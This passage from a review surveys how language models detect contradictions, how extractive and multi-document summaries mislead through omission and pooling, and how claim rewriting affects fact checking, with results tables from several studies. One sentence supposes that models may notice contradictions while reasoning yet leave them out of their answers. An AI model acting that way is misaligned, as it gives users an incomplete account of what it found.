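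In another version of the test, models that answered yes also had to quote the contradictory sentences. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.2-90B a similar task on the same documents. The table shows how often each reader answered yes. The first five rows are calculated from the shares published by Li and colleagues, and the rest come from Tan and colleagues.

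| Reader | Contradictory documents flagged | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMAv2 | 95% | 98% |
| PaLM2 | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 6% |
| People (150 documents) | 36% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2-90B | 62% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, majority of several answers | 79% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, reviewing its own answer | 67% | 14% |

A high figure in the middle column means little without the one beside it. LLaMAv2 flagged nearly every document, both contradictory and clean. GPT-4o found twice as many contradictions as GPT-4 but raised about seven times as many false alarms. Some of those false alarms may be real contradictions, because the clean documents include unedited articles and stories, which can contain contradictions of their own. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which tests for plot holes planted in short stories, also uses the original stories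 as its clean half.

Half of the documents in this test contain a contradiction, which makes the false alarms look less serious than they would be in practice. If only 50 of 1,000 texts contradicted themselves, then at the rates in the table GPT-4o would flag about 38 of them and 379 clean texts, so only one warning in eleven would be correct. If it reviewed its own answers first, it would flag about 34 of the 50 and 137 clean texts, and one warning in five would be correct.

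People did no better than GPT-4. Each of the 150 documents had one human reader, and the readers flagged 27 of the 75 contradictory documents and pointed to the planted sentence in 20. GPT-4 flagged 30 and found the sentence in 26. The *LegalWiz* reviewers noticed only 43% of the contradictions in the legal documents they read, but annotators on the same project agreed with one another about 95% of the time when they judged pairs of sentences already picked out for them. Remembering an earlier page while reading a later one seems to be much harder than judging two sentences side by side.

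GPT-4 picked out the planted sentence in 89.0% of documents where the clashing statements were more than four sentences apart, but in only 50.7% of those where they were in the same sentence. Li and colleagues think the type of contradiction explains this better than the distance. GPT-4 found 87.7% of the clashes between numbers but only 50.0% of those between emotions. Document length made no clear difference, though the longest documents would fill only a few pages.

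Gokul and colleagues tested models from the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families on sets of retrieved documents. The best, Claude 3 Sonnet with an instruction to think step by step, flagged 56.6% of the sets that contained a contradiction and about 5% of those that didn't (calculated from its precision). It detected 83% of the contradictions between two documents but 45% of those inside one document. The instruction to think step by step raised Sonnet's detection rate for contradictions inside a document from 21% to 45%, but cut Llama 3.3-70B's from 33% to under 3%.

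Gokul and colleagues conclude that models are better at comparing documents than at checking a single document for consistency. The wording of the question may also have contributed to the result, because it asked whether "the documents" contained conflicting information, which a model could take to mean conflicts between documents.

*LegalWiz* appears to show the opposite. Its combined detector had a precision of 89.5% on pairs from inside one document but only 66.1% on pairs from two documents, and Mantravadi and colleagues conclude that contradictions between documents are much harder to detect. Most of that drop comes from the large share of harmless pairs in the between-document set, where they made up five-sixths of the total. The detector flagged about 6% of the harmless pairs within documents and 8% of those between documents. It did miss more real contradictions between documents,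 12 of 51 compared with 4 of 38 within them. The detector also received pairs of sentences that a program had already selected, so it did not have to find them in a long text, which is where the models tested by Gokul and colleagues may have failed.

A model can also read a contradiction and ignore it. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) gave models logic puzzles with an explicit contradiction among the premises. GPT-4o scored 56.0% on a sample of these, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, scored 43.9% and ignored the contradiction in the rest. A model that does this when extracting claims, summarising or checking a text may pass the contradiction on to its reader.

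The models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show what the strongest systems of 2026 can do. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), which tested open models, leaves open whether larger frontier models detect contradictions better. It also leaves open whether models notice contradictions while reasoning but don't mention them in their answers. This is plausible, since GPT-4 found contradictions when told to look but seldom reported them.

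Another weakness of all the planted contradictions is that automatic insertion doesn't always imitate the way people contradict themselves, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The contradictions that models produce may differ from both. *Lost in Stories* found that in stories tens of thousands of words long, contradictions tend to appear around the middle and in passages where the model's next-word predictions were less certain. A checker with limited computing power could examine such passages first, but it would still have to find the earlier statement that each one contradicts.

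Longer texts don't necessarily contain more contradictions per page, although the number of pairs of statements that could contradict each other grows much faster than the length. *ConWriter* (2026), which presents a system for writing long stories, explains that a few errors spread over a longer story produce a lower rate, and that the rate also depends on the model and the story's structure. The work of checking still grows with the number of pairs, even if the number of contradictions doesn't.

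### Finding all the contradictions

A reader or a model may stop checking a text after finding one contradiction. Tan and colleagues took documents that each contained one planted contradiction and joined them in pairs. By majority vote over several answers, GPT-4o flagged 87.8% of the joined documents as contradictory but identified both planted sentences in only 4.6%.

One remedy, redact-and-retry, starts with a model reading the document and quoting the sentences that contradict each other. A program deletes those sentences and gives the model the remaining text, repeating this until the model finds nothing more. Finally, the model reviews all the quoted sentences together and keeps only those it still considers inconsistent.

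The repeated searches raised the share of original documents, each with one planted contradiction, in which GPT-4o named the planted sentence from 53.6% to 63.4%. They also raised the average number of sentences it quoted from 2.1 to 6.4. The final review cut that average to 2.3 but discarded some correct sentences, and the share fell to 57.1%. For Llama 3.2-90B, the review cancelled the gain (41.2% before and 40.8% after). Tan and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial, which seems overstated for these documents.

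With the full method, 28.9% of the sentences GPT-4o quoted were scored as correct. This figure understates its performance because the test counts only the planted sentence as correct, while the prompt asks for sentences that contradict each other. A model that quotes exactly the right two sentences therefore scores 50%.

The method can't reduce false alarms, because the model's first answer decides whether the document counts as contradictory. If the model wrongly answers yes, the final review must keep at least one sentence. Tan and colleagues also tried a review that could reject every sentence. It lowered GPT-4o's false alarms from 39.9% to 35.6% of clean documents, but also the share of contradictory documents flagged, from 76.3% to 71.2%.

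### Repairing a contradiction

An editor who knows that a text gives both 2017 and 2019 for Varga's departure can keep either year or delete both. If 2019 is correct, keeping 2017 makes the text consistent but false. It also removes the only sign of an error that a reader without a source could have seen, so a careless correction can leave readers worse off than the contradiction did. Deleting both years avoids the false claim, though the text then lacks the correct date.

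Outside evidence resolves some contradictions. Mantravadi and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires 30 days' notice in one clause and 90 in another. If a law requires 90 days, a search can show which clause is correct. If no law applies, a person has to decide which clause the parties meant.

Without outside evidence of which contradictory statement is true, a program could keep the one that agrees with more of the text. This would work if a model made each of its mistakes independently, but Min and colleagues suspected that early mistakes lead to later ones. For example, three sentences that assume someone left in 2017 may all result from the same mistake.

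*ConWriter* handles contradictions during writing by keeping a memory of the story, checking new passages and repairing them. This suits fiction, where later chapters have to fit what earlier ones establish. In a biography, the same method could introduce errors. If the opening paragraph wrongly says that Varga left in 2017 and the model later writes the correct year, 2019, a system that treats its memory as correct will change 2019 to 2017.

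## Accurate statements that add up to a false conclusion

A text can mislead even if it has no contradictions and takes every sentence from a reliable source. Extractive summaries are the clearest test of this, because a program makes them by copying sentences or clauses from a document and adding nothing. Any false message in such a summary comes from what the program left out and which passages it put side by side.

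### Summaries made of copied sentences

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, collected 1,600 of these summaries, made by 16 systems from 100 English news articles. The copied passages stayed in their original order. Two people compared each summary with its article and found at least one of five problems in 484 summaries (30.3%).

| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
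|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "she" or "that" refers to something different than it did in the article | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has nothing clear to refer to | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A word such as "but", or a clause, attaches to the wrong neighbour and suggests a false link | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | Such a word or clause lacks the passage it needs | 10.7% |
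| Other misleading information | The reader gets a false impression in some other way | 4.9% |

The shares add up to more than 30.3% because some summaries had several problems.

One of the articles reports that most climbers who try to reach the top of Mount Everest fail, but that they leave behind thousands of pounds of trash. It then says "That's why" a team from the Indian army plans to go up and collect at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. One system copied the sentence about failed climbers and the sentence beginning "That's why", but left out the text about trash between them. Its summary therefore gives the climbers' failure as the reason for the army's trip.

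A second system, which copied clauses, put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", though the climbers had died trying to reach the summit. A third system's summary opened with "But they do leave their trash", so the reader can't tell who "they" are.

The third summary is confusing but doesn't tell the reader anything false, and the same is true of most of the 30.3%. The problems that do mislead the reader (the two "incorrect" types and the misleading summaries) affect at most 160 summaries, or 10%. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues cite the FRANK study, which found that about 42% of summaries written in new words, from the same collection of news articles, were unfaithful. Copying therefore seems to prevent many errors, though not all.

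Zhang and colleagues also didn't label false links that are implied without a linking word, because these were rare in their data and annotators would have disagreed about them. A summary that suggests that one event caused another by placing them side by side would be counted only if both annotators found it misleading.

The simplest system, which copied the first three sentences of each article, had the fewest problems, since the opening of a news story is usually coherent. The two worst were "oracle" systems, which pick the passages that most closely match the wording of a human-written summary. ROUGE, the metric that summarisation researchers used most at the time, gives higher scores for that kind of match.

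### What the metrics of the time missed

Zhang and colleagues scored each summary from 0 to 5 by the number of problem types it contained, and compared these scores with those of five automatic metrics. ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, had a correlation of −0.04 with the human score. FactCC, which checks whether the source supports each sentence in a summary, reached 0.11, and DAE, which checks smaller grammatical links, reached 0.05. QuestEval, which compares answers to questions about the two texts, reached 0.17, and BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, reached 0.37. Checks of single sentences could be expected to do poorly, because every sentence in the summaries appears in the article.

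Their own metric, ExtEval, adds up four checks.

1. A program works out which expressions in the article refer to the same thing, does the same for the summary, and flags any expression that has changed its reference.
2. It flags a summary that first mentions something as "he" or "the team" when the article had introduced it earlier.
3. It flags a linking word such as "but" if the neighbouring sentence it depends on is missing, and a clause that has lost the clause before it.
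4. It measures how positive or negative each sentence is, averages these values for the summary and for the article, and takes the difference.

The first three checks give 0 or 1, and the last gives a number between 0 and 1. The total had a correlation of 0.54 with the human score. The first check was right about 28 of the 32 summaries it flagged, but it missed more than half of the incorrect references. A simple repair program then replaced the faulty expression with the first mention in the article, which fixed 16 of the 28.

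ExtEval is good at detecting dangling words, which a program can spot from the form of the text. Its correlation with human judgement was 0.04 on summaries that mislead only through what they select (the last row of the table). The sentiment check alone had a correlation of 0.14.

### When leaving something out is an error

The annotators marked one summary as misleading, though nothing in it is false, because a reader could believe that the football players and professional wrestlers in the story had won an eating contest and eaten 13 pounds of steak. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) describes a similar fault in news articles. An article has context bias if it leaves out important facts that a reasonable reader would need to interpret its main claim fairly, "even if everything stated is technically true". For instance, an article may report that a drug was found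 effective in testing without mentioning that the only trial had 30 participants, lasted two weeks and was funded by the manufacturer.

Every summary leaves things out, though, so there is a good case for not calling omission an error. Readers want different facts, so nobody can list in advance the ones a summary must contain, and a metric that penalizes omissions will reward length. People also disagree about which omissions mislead. At least one of Zhang and colleagues' two annotators called 149 summaries misleading, but both did so for only 79, even after each had rechecked the cases that only the other had flagged. If careful readers agree on only about half of the summaries that either one flags, an automatic score may reflect little more than its designer's taste.

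An omission alone also doesn't show that a writer meant to mislead. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) presents OmiGraph, a program that compares an article with other coverage, finds what the article left out, and infers the intention behind the omission. In one example, an article left out a report that Chicago would sue the Trump administration over a funding threat, along with the mayor's statement that the city's police would not become "political pawns". OmiGraph inferred that the article was meant to obscure the context of the city's stance. That may be right, but a reporter can also leave out a quotation for lack of space.

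On the other side, people read a summary because they haven't read the source, so they can't see what is missing. Someone who reads that a drug worked, and not that it worked in 30 people for two weeks, may make the same decision as someone who reads an invented result. Intention doesn't matter much for this argument. Saul's negligent misleading covers a writer who simply took too little care. And the fault is often cheap to fix. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, reports that misleading previews rarely change the topic of a story but distort its perspective or implication. Missing background was the main cause, and putting the background back often worked without much rewriting. (A language model assigned the causes, from a list that two experts had drawn up, so the ranking depends on its judgement.)

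A narrower rule addresses most of both arguments. An omission is an error if people who read only the summary would draw a conclusion about its main point that people who read the source would reject. By this rule, a summary can leave out the year in which Varga joined Tarn Meters, but not "The firm lost money in all three", because without that sentence readers will think that Tarn recovered. The rule doesn't require a summary to be complete, and it replaces the vague question "is this misleading?" with one that can be answered, such as "did Tarn recover?" Researchers could ask that question of one group that has read only the summary and another that has read the source. Zhang and colleagues' annotators saw both texts, so none of them read the summary as someone without the source would.

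The rule assumes that the missing fact is in the source. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* gives the example of a city whose spending on "administration" rose by 20% in a year, mostly because the city had reclassified the budget category. If the city's own report doesn't mention the change, a summary of the report can be faithful and still mislead readers. A checker then has to look elsewhere. OmiGraph searches related news, and *Latent Causal Void* (2026) goes further by writing out the missing fact as a sentence instead of only flagging an omission.

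Models have difficulty with this kind of error when they lack outside evidence. *RCMN* tested them on messages with a little context. The models could often tell how readers would interpret a message, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when it did so by omitting information.

### Combining several sources

A writer who summarises several documents may combine them into a claim that none of them makes. Suppose one report correctly states that Tarn Meters had 300 employees in 2014, another correctly states that a rival had 260 in 2017, and Tarn had shrunk to 220 by then. A summary that uses the two reported figures to conclude that Tarn is the larger firm is wrong, although both figures are accurate.

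Pooling results from different groups can lead to a false conclusion even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose Tarn tests its old and new meters in warm and cold towns.

| | Old meters that failed | New meters that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Warm towns | 24 of 200 (12%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Cold towns | 20 of 50 (40%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| All towns | 44 of 250 (17.6%) | 75 of 250 (30%) |

The new meter fails less often than the old one in both warm and cold towns. It looks worse overall because Tarn sent most of the new meters to cold towns, where both kinds fail more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The sentence "30% of the new meters failed, against 17.6% of the old ones" is true, and a checker that adds up the figures will confirm it, but a reader will conclude that Tarn should keep the old meter.

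*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) examines whether programs combine sources properly. The main test used Rotten Tomatoes, a website whose staff read the critics' reviews of a film and write a short statement of the consensus. The tone of that statement should match the share of positive reviews. The researchers trained a program to score tone and calculated R², which is 1 if the tone predicts the share perfectly. The statements written by people reached 0.70, those by GPT-4 0.81, and those by the other models between 0.16 and 0.61.

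The researchers then shuffled the reviews, which doesn't change the critics' view of a film. The tone of the summaries changed anyway, though less for GPT-4 than for most of the other models. Next they took films with mixed reviews and removed the positive reviews 10% at a time, then did the same with the negative ones. The tone should have shifted gradually with the mix of reviews, but it tended to jump between praise and criticism, and only after a large change in the reviews. GPT-4's R² was only 0.46 on these altered sets. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the original statements in training, in which case GPT-4's first result partly reflects memorisation.

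They ran similar tests on medical reviews, but the results are less informative. The program that judged whether a text reported a significant effect agreed with the statistics for only 68.6% of human-written reviews, so it couldn't measure the models very precisely.

Their remedy is to have a model write five different summaries. A second program estimates the overall verdict from the sources and picks the summary closest to it. For PRIMERA, a model built for summarising several documents, this raised R² on films from 0.61 to 0.75, but GPT-4 barely improved. If no summary matches, the system can decline to answer, and with Pegasus it declined for 36% of the medical reviews. The method works only if somebody knows in advance which property the summary has to get right, such as tone or the presence of an effect, so it wouldn't help with a history of Tarn.

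Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested the medical case more directly in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* They turned the conclusions of 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, into 284 questions. Each asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same when patients receive a treatment, and a model can also answer that the effect is uncertain or the data insufficient. The models received the studies the Cochrane experts had used. The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the experts on 62.4% of the questions.

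It matched the experts on 92% of the questions where every study agreed with their conclusion, and on 41% where none did. A review can reach a conclusion that none of its studies supports when each trial is too small to show an effect that appears once a statistician pools them, or when every trial reports a benefit that the reviewers don't trust because the trials were badly run.

The gap between 92% and 41% is partly due to the method. Polzak and colleagues counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3, shown only that study, gave the experts' answer. The 41% therefore comes from questions that the model got wrong when shown each study alone, no doubt sometimes because it misread the study. Still, those are the questions where combining the evidence matters most. Guessing among the five answers would be right 20% of the time.

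The models were weakest when the experts had called an effect uncertain, and tended to give a definite answer instead. Telling them to consider the design of each study and grade the evidence didn't remove the pattern. Reasoning models were not consistently better than others. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Models from 2026 also overstate agreement. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM the same 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Each tool had to write a synthesis on ten themes and was told not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. On the theme of agreement, NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". Two experts,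 who didn't know which tool had written which text, judged that all three texts expressed more confidence on this theme than the articles justified.

The articles also use the term in two senses, for a stream of warm, dry air and for the wider weather pattern around it. A writer who pools findings about the two makes much the same mistake as a biographer who merges two men called Dick Hanley. When the tools recorded which sense each article used, they matched the published human review for 64% to 75% of the articles.

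Another error would pass any comparison with the sources. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as do several of the articles. The 1968 article that first described the mechanism has warm, *dry* air above a moist layer. Counting sources doesn't help here, because later articles may repeat an earlier mistake.

The number of citations can also mislead. The human review found that only 18 of the 102 articles discuss the plume in any depth, while the other 84 mention it only in passing. Claude Code's synthesis cited 79 articles, 61 of which were passing mentions. A reader who sees so many citations will probably think that a large literature has studied the plume closely.

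The experts found the syntheses largely accurate. The one who had not worked on the earlier human review gave the tools 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy but 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues think their instructions contributed to the low insight scores, because every rule penalised unsupported statements and none rewarded justified inferences. The tools could label a sentence as a "cross-article synthesis inference", but the instructions didn't define the label, and both experts found the labelling unclear. A tool under such rules will seldom invent a link between sources the way the AI Overview in the Munich case did, but it will also seldom report a real link that no single source mentions.

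### Conclusions that a text states

A false conclusion is easier to catch if the writer states it. If the shortened story of Varga ended with "Varga turned the firm around", an extractor could list that sentence as a claim.

The conclusion that Varga turned the firm around is still harder to check than a date. A checker is unlikely to find a page that addresses it directly, so they have to find information about the sales, the losses and the lost customer, and consider the three together. A search program may return an article about three years of rising sales, which fits part of the conclusion.

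*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models accept a claim after confirming only its most prominent part, without checking that the evidence supports the rest. Existing tests can't detect this because their false claims usually contain an error in the prominent part, such as a wrong number, so a model that checks only that part still rejects them.

The researchers therefore built false claims whose prominent part is true. They started from true claims about clinical trials, results tables and charts. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed five facts from the source, wrote statements about how the facts relate, and drew conclusions from those statements. It then changed one relation or conclusion and wrote a new claim that kept the facts but included the change. One person checked the new claims and kept 583 of 685.

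One clinical trial is open only to Japanese women with HER2-positive breast tumours larger than 2 cm. The false claim about it has the right cancer and tumour size, but describes the trial as open to women of any geographic or ethnic background. The table shows results for four of the eight commercial models on claims about clinical trials.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | New false claims rejected |
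|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| o4-mini | 86.1% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |

All eight models rejected fewer of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones. The rejection rate fell by 5.4 to 14.2 percentage points for clinical trials and by 4.8 to 26.7 for charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected a quarter of the true claims, so some of its apparent robustness comes from rejecting more claims of every kind. GPT-5.4's rate fell only 2.0 points on tables, which is within the reported sampling error of about 3 points.

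To find out why the models failed, Liu and colleagues supplied some of the missing steps. Giving a model the five relevant facts didn't consistently help, so finding them was not the main difficulty. Adding statements about how the facts relate did help. Adding the correct conclusions as well brought most models close to a perfect score on trials and tables, but a model then only had to compare the claim with a conclusion it had been given.

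Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem either. The researchers gave Gemini 3.0 Flash five prompts, from lenient to strict, and in two of them they told it to split the claim into parts first. With stricter prompts, the model rejected more false claims but also more true ones. Even when it split the claim and had to find support for every part, it did worse on the new false claims than on ordinary false claims.

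Liu and colleagues conclude that models can't yet reason across several pieces of evidence. Their examples support this less well than their overall results do. The claim about the Japanese trial can be checked without combining evidence, because one line of the entry criteria contradicts it. A checker that separated out "women of any ethnic background can enrol" and looked for evidence would find that line.

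Some of the labels are also debatable. One altered conclusion is that a method called TVmax consistently gives the highest accuracy in all settings. In the source table, TVmax beats its rivals in both settings where it was tested, and there is no TVmax result for the third. The conclusion goes too far, but a model that accepted it wouldn't be misreading the table.

### Separate checks for facts and inferences

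A checker could treat claims that need only a matching passage differently from claims that need reasoning. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for summaries.

1. GPT-4o splits the summary into claims about the size of a sentence or clause, and replaces pronouns with names. The researchers avoid smaller pieces in order to preserve the meaning.
2. It sorts the claims. A claim is extractive if a passage in the source can support or refute it directly, and inferential if somebody has to reason from the evidence. The system drops opinions and other claims that it considers unverifiable.
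3. Two small models check each extractive claim, which fails only if both find it unsupported.
4. For each inferential claim, GPT-4o lists supporting facts, writes out numbered steps from the facts to a verdict, and checks the steps one by one.
5. The summary passes only if every remaining claim passes.

In the published example, a sentence from Wikipedia says that SriLankan Airlines has an all-Airbus fleet apart from its discontinued air taxi service. The evidence confirms that the airline gave up the air taxis but contains nothing about the makeup of the rest of the fleet. A careless checker might have accepted the whole sentence because the part about the air taxis is supported. HalluTree treats the two parts separately in its written steps and marks the claim as unsupported.

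Oomen and colleagues tested HalluTree on five sets of summaries and claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported texts that a checker passes and the share of unsupported texts that it flags. HalluTree averaged 74.6%. The average fell to 67.2% when they sent every claim through the quick check for extractive claims, and to 72.6% when they sent every claim through the reasoning steps. Most of the benefit comes from reasoning, while sorting the claims adds about two points and saves computing. GPT-4o on its own also averaged 72.6%, and Bespoke-MiniCheck, a smaller model trained for checking, averaged 76.1%. With HalluTree, unlike Bespoke-MiniCheck, a person can read the steps and see which one is wrong.

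HalluTree's supporting facts can include elementary knowledge that it doesn't verify. In the story of Tarn, "rising sales mean a healthy firm" might pass as elementary knowledge, and the system would then wrongly conclude that the firm recovered. The sorting step could also miss the error, because "Varga turned the firm around" sounds like a judgement. HalluTree could drop it as unverifiable and pass the rest of the text, even though readers are most likely to remember that sentence.

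## Rewriting each claim so that it carries its context

HalluTree replaces pronouns with names before it checks a claim. This is a simple form of decontextualisation, which means rewriting an extracted claim so that a checker can judge it without the text it came from. Other methods also add a profession, a date or a condition. They still check each claim separately, but the claim now includes some of its original context.

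Suppose the merged biography of Dick Hanley introduces him as a swimmer born in 1936 and later states "He died in 1970", which is true only of the football coach. To show how an added detail can affect the verdict, the table gives five versions of that claim and how a perfect checker with both men's Wikipedia pages would judge each one.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| He died in 1970. | None | The claim doesn't identify anyone. |
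| Dick Hanley died in 1970. | Supported | The coach's page gives that year. |
| Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970. | Not supported | The swimmer did not die in 1970. |
| Dick Hanley, the football coach, died in 1970. | Supported | The coach did, but the text was about the swimmer. |
| Dick Hanley, the football coach born in 1936, died in 1970. | Not supported | The birth year is the swimmer's. |

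Adding "the swimmer" exposes the merger. Adding "the football coach" hides it, because the program that rewrote the claim picked the wrong Hanley. A language model could easily make this mistake if it had learned in training that the coach died in 1970. The last version fails because of the birth year, even though the coach did die that year. That failure is useful here, but if a biography of the coach had a wrong birth year and no other mistake, copying that year into every claim would make them all fail.

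The date of a claim can matter as much as a person's profession. The 2016 article that supports "Varga is chief executive of Tarn Meters" doesn't support "Varga was chief executive of Tarn Meters in 2020".

### How much to add

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) sets two conditions for a good rewrite. The rewritten claim must mean on its own what the original meant in its text, so that it picks out the right person, place or event. It must also add as little as possible. The paper defines this second condition using E(*m*), the set of documents that fully support a rewritten claim *m*. Among the rewrites that meet the first condition, the best has the largest E(*m*).

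One example is a claim that "she" won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986, from a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson. If the rewrite gives only her name, a checker could accept evidence about another Ann Jansson. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Adding that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF identifies her more exactly, but few documents about her will mention her date of birth, so a checker might reject a true claim.

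Nobody can count all the documents that would support a claim, so the method approximates the second condition with two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo.

1. The model names the claim's main subject and considers whether it knows of several people or things with that name. If it does, it chooses a kind of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession, birth year or place. "Charles Osgood" needs such a detail and "Julius Robert Oppenheimer" doesn't.
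2. The model rewrites the claim to include that detail, using the text as context.

The first step depends on the model's memory. Neither Ruth Varga is famous, so the model would probably treat the name as unambiguous and leave "Ruth Varga published her first novel in 2016" unchanged, and the claim would pass. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* criticises the method for relying on the model's memory instead of the text, and for making the model choose a person even when the text doesn't show which one is meant. The first criticism is slightly overstated, since the second step does use the text.

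Gunjal and Durrett tested how often added context does harm by rewriting 812 claims from ChatGPT answers with two existing prompts, a loose one and the stricter one from SAFE. For each rewritten claim that contained at least two of the answer's facts, a language model wrote an article that supported every fact in the answer except one that the rewrite had added. For instance, one rewrite turned "The album was released in 2018" into a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" *compilation* album. If the article confirms the year but never calls the album a compilation, a checker passes the original claim and fails the rewritten one.

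This happened to 13.4% of claims with the loose prompt and 3.9% with the strict one. Gunjal and Durrett read these cases and judged that the rewriting had added too much in 72.5% and 43.8% of them, or about 9.7% and 1.7% of all claims. At the average rate of about 6%, an answer with 15 claims has about a 60% chance of containing at least one such claim, if the claims are independent. The experiment measured only the two older prompts. Gunjal and Durrett tested their own molecular method on the ambiguous names that Chiang and Lee had collected, and report that it balances accuracy with small additions.

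### Which part of the claim to check

A rewritten claim contains several facts, so a checker has to know which of them it is judging. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates the problem with a sentence from a false biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting the sentence gives three claims: he was a director, he was highly influential, and he worked in the 1930s. Two are true, so the sentence scores 2/3. If a program then adds context to each claim, all three mention the 1930s and the sentence scores 0/3. Rewriting each sentence before splitting it raises the score instead, because true background such as "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" is counted as a claim repeatedly.

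Their method, DnDScore, uses one prompt that returns every claim in two forms, short and rewritten. The checker receives the reference document and the rewritten claim as context, but judges only whether the short claim is true or false.

On biographies written by 12 language models, checking the short claims alone gave an average score of 33.0%. DnDScore gave 51.6%, and a variant that rewrote the sentences before splitting them gave 61.5%. The biographies were the same each time, so the choice of procedure nearly doubled the score. Wanner and colleagues support their method with examples but do not compare the scores with human verdicts, so it isn't clear which score is most accurate.

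Adding context in this way changed 17.0% of the verdicts, with 16.5% of claims going from false to true and only 0.5% from true to false. Many of these changes are probably improvements, because "Susan Sarandon has appeared in several television series" is easier to check than "She has appeared in several television series". But exposing cross-claim errors requires changing verdicts from true to false. These biographies offered few chances to do so, since the checker had the right person's Wikipedia page from the start. The words "Given the following context" may also have led the checker, a small language model, to treat the context as true.

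Adding details to a claim can introduce errors. In one published example, "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family" failed the check on its own but passed once the program had described him as a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. Wanner and colleagues present this as a case where context helped. But Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, married to his sister, Crown Princess Victoria, so the checker accepted a claim that contained a false detail.

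In the other example, the program gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera a second name that belongs to a different wrestler. An ordinary checker rejected the rewritten claim. DnDScore accepted it because the short claim, "He began his wrestling career", is true. The method is designed to protect true claims from bad rewrites in this way. But a checker that overlooks false context might also accept "She published her first novel in 2016" when the context names the chief executive of Tarn Meters, and so miss that the text merges two people.

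False additions may be fairly common. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, a language model judged whether each extracted claim followed from its sentence, the surrounding text and the user's question. With the extraction prompt from DnDScore, 10.9% of claims did not follow, compared with 3.4% for SAFE and 0.8% for VeriScore. Some of these failures will have had causes other than added context.

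*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the context separate from the claim and checks it too. It writes a simple fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, is located in, Europe). A complex fact also has qualifiers. For example, (France, has population of, 64.5 million) has one qualifier for the year 2026 and another that excludes the overseas departments. A language model checks the whole fact and marks the parts that are wrong. The basic fact and its qualifiers each count as one unit, and the score is the fraction of distinct units that are supported. If a text says Varga ran Tarn Meters from 2015 to 2018, only the end date is wrong, so the fact scores 2/3. A checker that treated the sentence as a single claim would give it 0.

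On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores had a correlation of about 0.9 with human annotators' scores and differed from them by about 8 points on average, compared with about 9 for VeriScore. But the human scores are FActScores, which miss mergers, so this agreement is no evidence that TriQua finds cross-claim errors.

One of TriQua's rules could even hide a merger of two people. Under this rule, general facts about a person should be separate facts rather than qualifiers, which keeps each fact small. Qualifiers are better suited to times, places and conditions. The Hanley biography would then become (Dick Hanley, is, a swimmer) and (Dick Hanley, died in, 1970), and each fact has support on a page about one of the two men.

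### When the text leaves the meaning open

A program that must complete every claim will sometimes have to guess. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* proposes Claimify, an extraction method that works through an answer sentence by sentence and can decline to complete a claim.

1. It keeps only the parts of a sentence that a checker could verify.
2. It looks for ambiguity, and considers whether the user's question and the nearby sentences resolve it. The standard is whether a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning. If they wouldn't, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.
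3. It splits the remaining sentences into claims and puts context that it has inferred in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

For example, a sentence might credit AI with advancing renewable energy and sustainable agriculture "at Company A and Company B". If the text also mentions that A builds solar panels and B reduces farms' water use, readers will match each company with one field. If the text only calls both companies environmental pioneers, readers can't tell which company worked in which field, and Claimify drops the sentence. Dropping it avoids a wrong guess but also excludes it from the score, so a text full of ambiguous sentences can score as high as a clear one.

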